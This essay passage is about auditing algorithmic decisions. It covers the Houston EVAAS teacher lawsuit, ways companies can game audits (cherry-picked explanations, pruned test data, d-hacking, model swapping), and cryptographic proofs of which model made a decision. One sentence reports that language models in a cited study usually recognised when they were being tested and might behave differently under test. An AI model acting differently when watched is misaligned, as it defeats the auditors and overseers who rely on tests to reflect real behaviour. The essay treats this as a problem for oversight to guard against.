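### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district used EVAAS, proprietary software that estimates how much each teacher improves students' test scores, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers sued, arguing that they had no way to check their EVAAS scores. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal reports that experts with access to the source code concluded that teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. The district also acknowledged that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning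 the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

In 2017 a federal court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process. The court wrote that if a public agency makes "high stakes employment decisions based on secret algorithms" without minimum due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy. The parties settled a few months later, so the court never decided whether the scores were accurate.

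The teachers' complaint suggests testing whether an independent expert can reproduce a person's score from the data and method that the person is allowed to see. EVAAS would fail this test, because each score also depended on other teachers' data. Constitutional due process binds public bodies, so a teacher at a private school could not have brought the same claim.

A federal court in West Virginia reached a similar conclusion about a proprietary algorithm that cut a disabled woman's Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000. According to Katyal, the court objected that the company gave no information about which factors the algorithm considered.

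### Passing a check without meeting the duty

Companies often control the evidence that outsiders use to check them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are a poor safeguard when the company and the affected person have opposing interests. A company can choose an explanation tool's settings, such as the reference profile, to produce convenient reasons, and an auditor without access to the model can't tell. An auditor with access has little need for the company's explanation, because testing the model directly is better. I find this convincing as a case against using explanations to police companies, but applicants to an honest lender can still use explanations to find errors in their data.

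A company can also influence the result by choosing the test data. The invented lender approved 360 of 600 men and 200 of 400 women. If it removes 80 of the refused women from the file, calling their applications incomplete, the women's approval rate rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, above the men's 60 percent.

Choosing the model with the best test result can be misleading even if every measurement is honest. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking, in a 2024 paper of that name. Suppose a lender trains twenty models, each with a true gap of six points between men and women, and tests each one on a different sample of 400 men and 400 women. The measured gaps will typically be off by three or four points, so the best of the twenty will probably show almost no gap. The lender can report that figure truthfully, but the gap will reappear when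 the lender uses the model. An auditor can guard against this by testing the chosen model on new records that the lender did not select.

A company could give auditors a different model from the one it uses on customers. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A language model might also behave differently under test without anyone planning it, since the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study usually recognised a test when applications differed only in names.

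### Checking which model made the decision

A court can order a company to disclose its model, and in the EU a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to an authority or a court. But the judge may not know whether the disclosed model is the one that made the decision.

A simple check is to collect old decisions and run the disclosed model on the same data. If it reproduces 300 randomly chosen decisions, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that something else produced fewer than 1 percent of all the decisions. Getting the decisions from applicants would be safer than using the company's logs, because a company that swapped its model could also change the logs.

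Cryptography may allow checks on a company's model without revealing it. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model that no longer matches if the model changes. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing the model. An auditor could approve the model behind the code, and each refusal letter could include a proof that this model produced the applicant's score.

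These proofs have become much faster. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving a fairness score for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The paper on an earlier system, OATH, estimated 115 days for a slightly smaller network. *Certified but Private* (2026) covers proofs that a network has passed a solver's check. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, one proof took about 23 seconds to produce and one second to verify. The original check took about a ten-thousandth of a second, so secrecy still accounts for most of the computing time.

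A cryptographic proof can't show that the company measured the right thing or used honest test data. The company also needs a new commitment whenever it retrains the model. In CK's case, a proof could have shown that the formula the credit agency had committed to produced her score from her recorded data. It would not have shown that the data were correct or given her the intelligible explanation that the Court of Justice requires.
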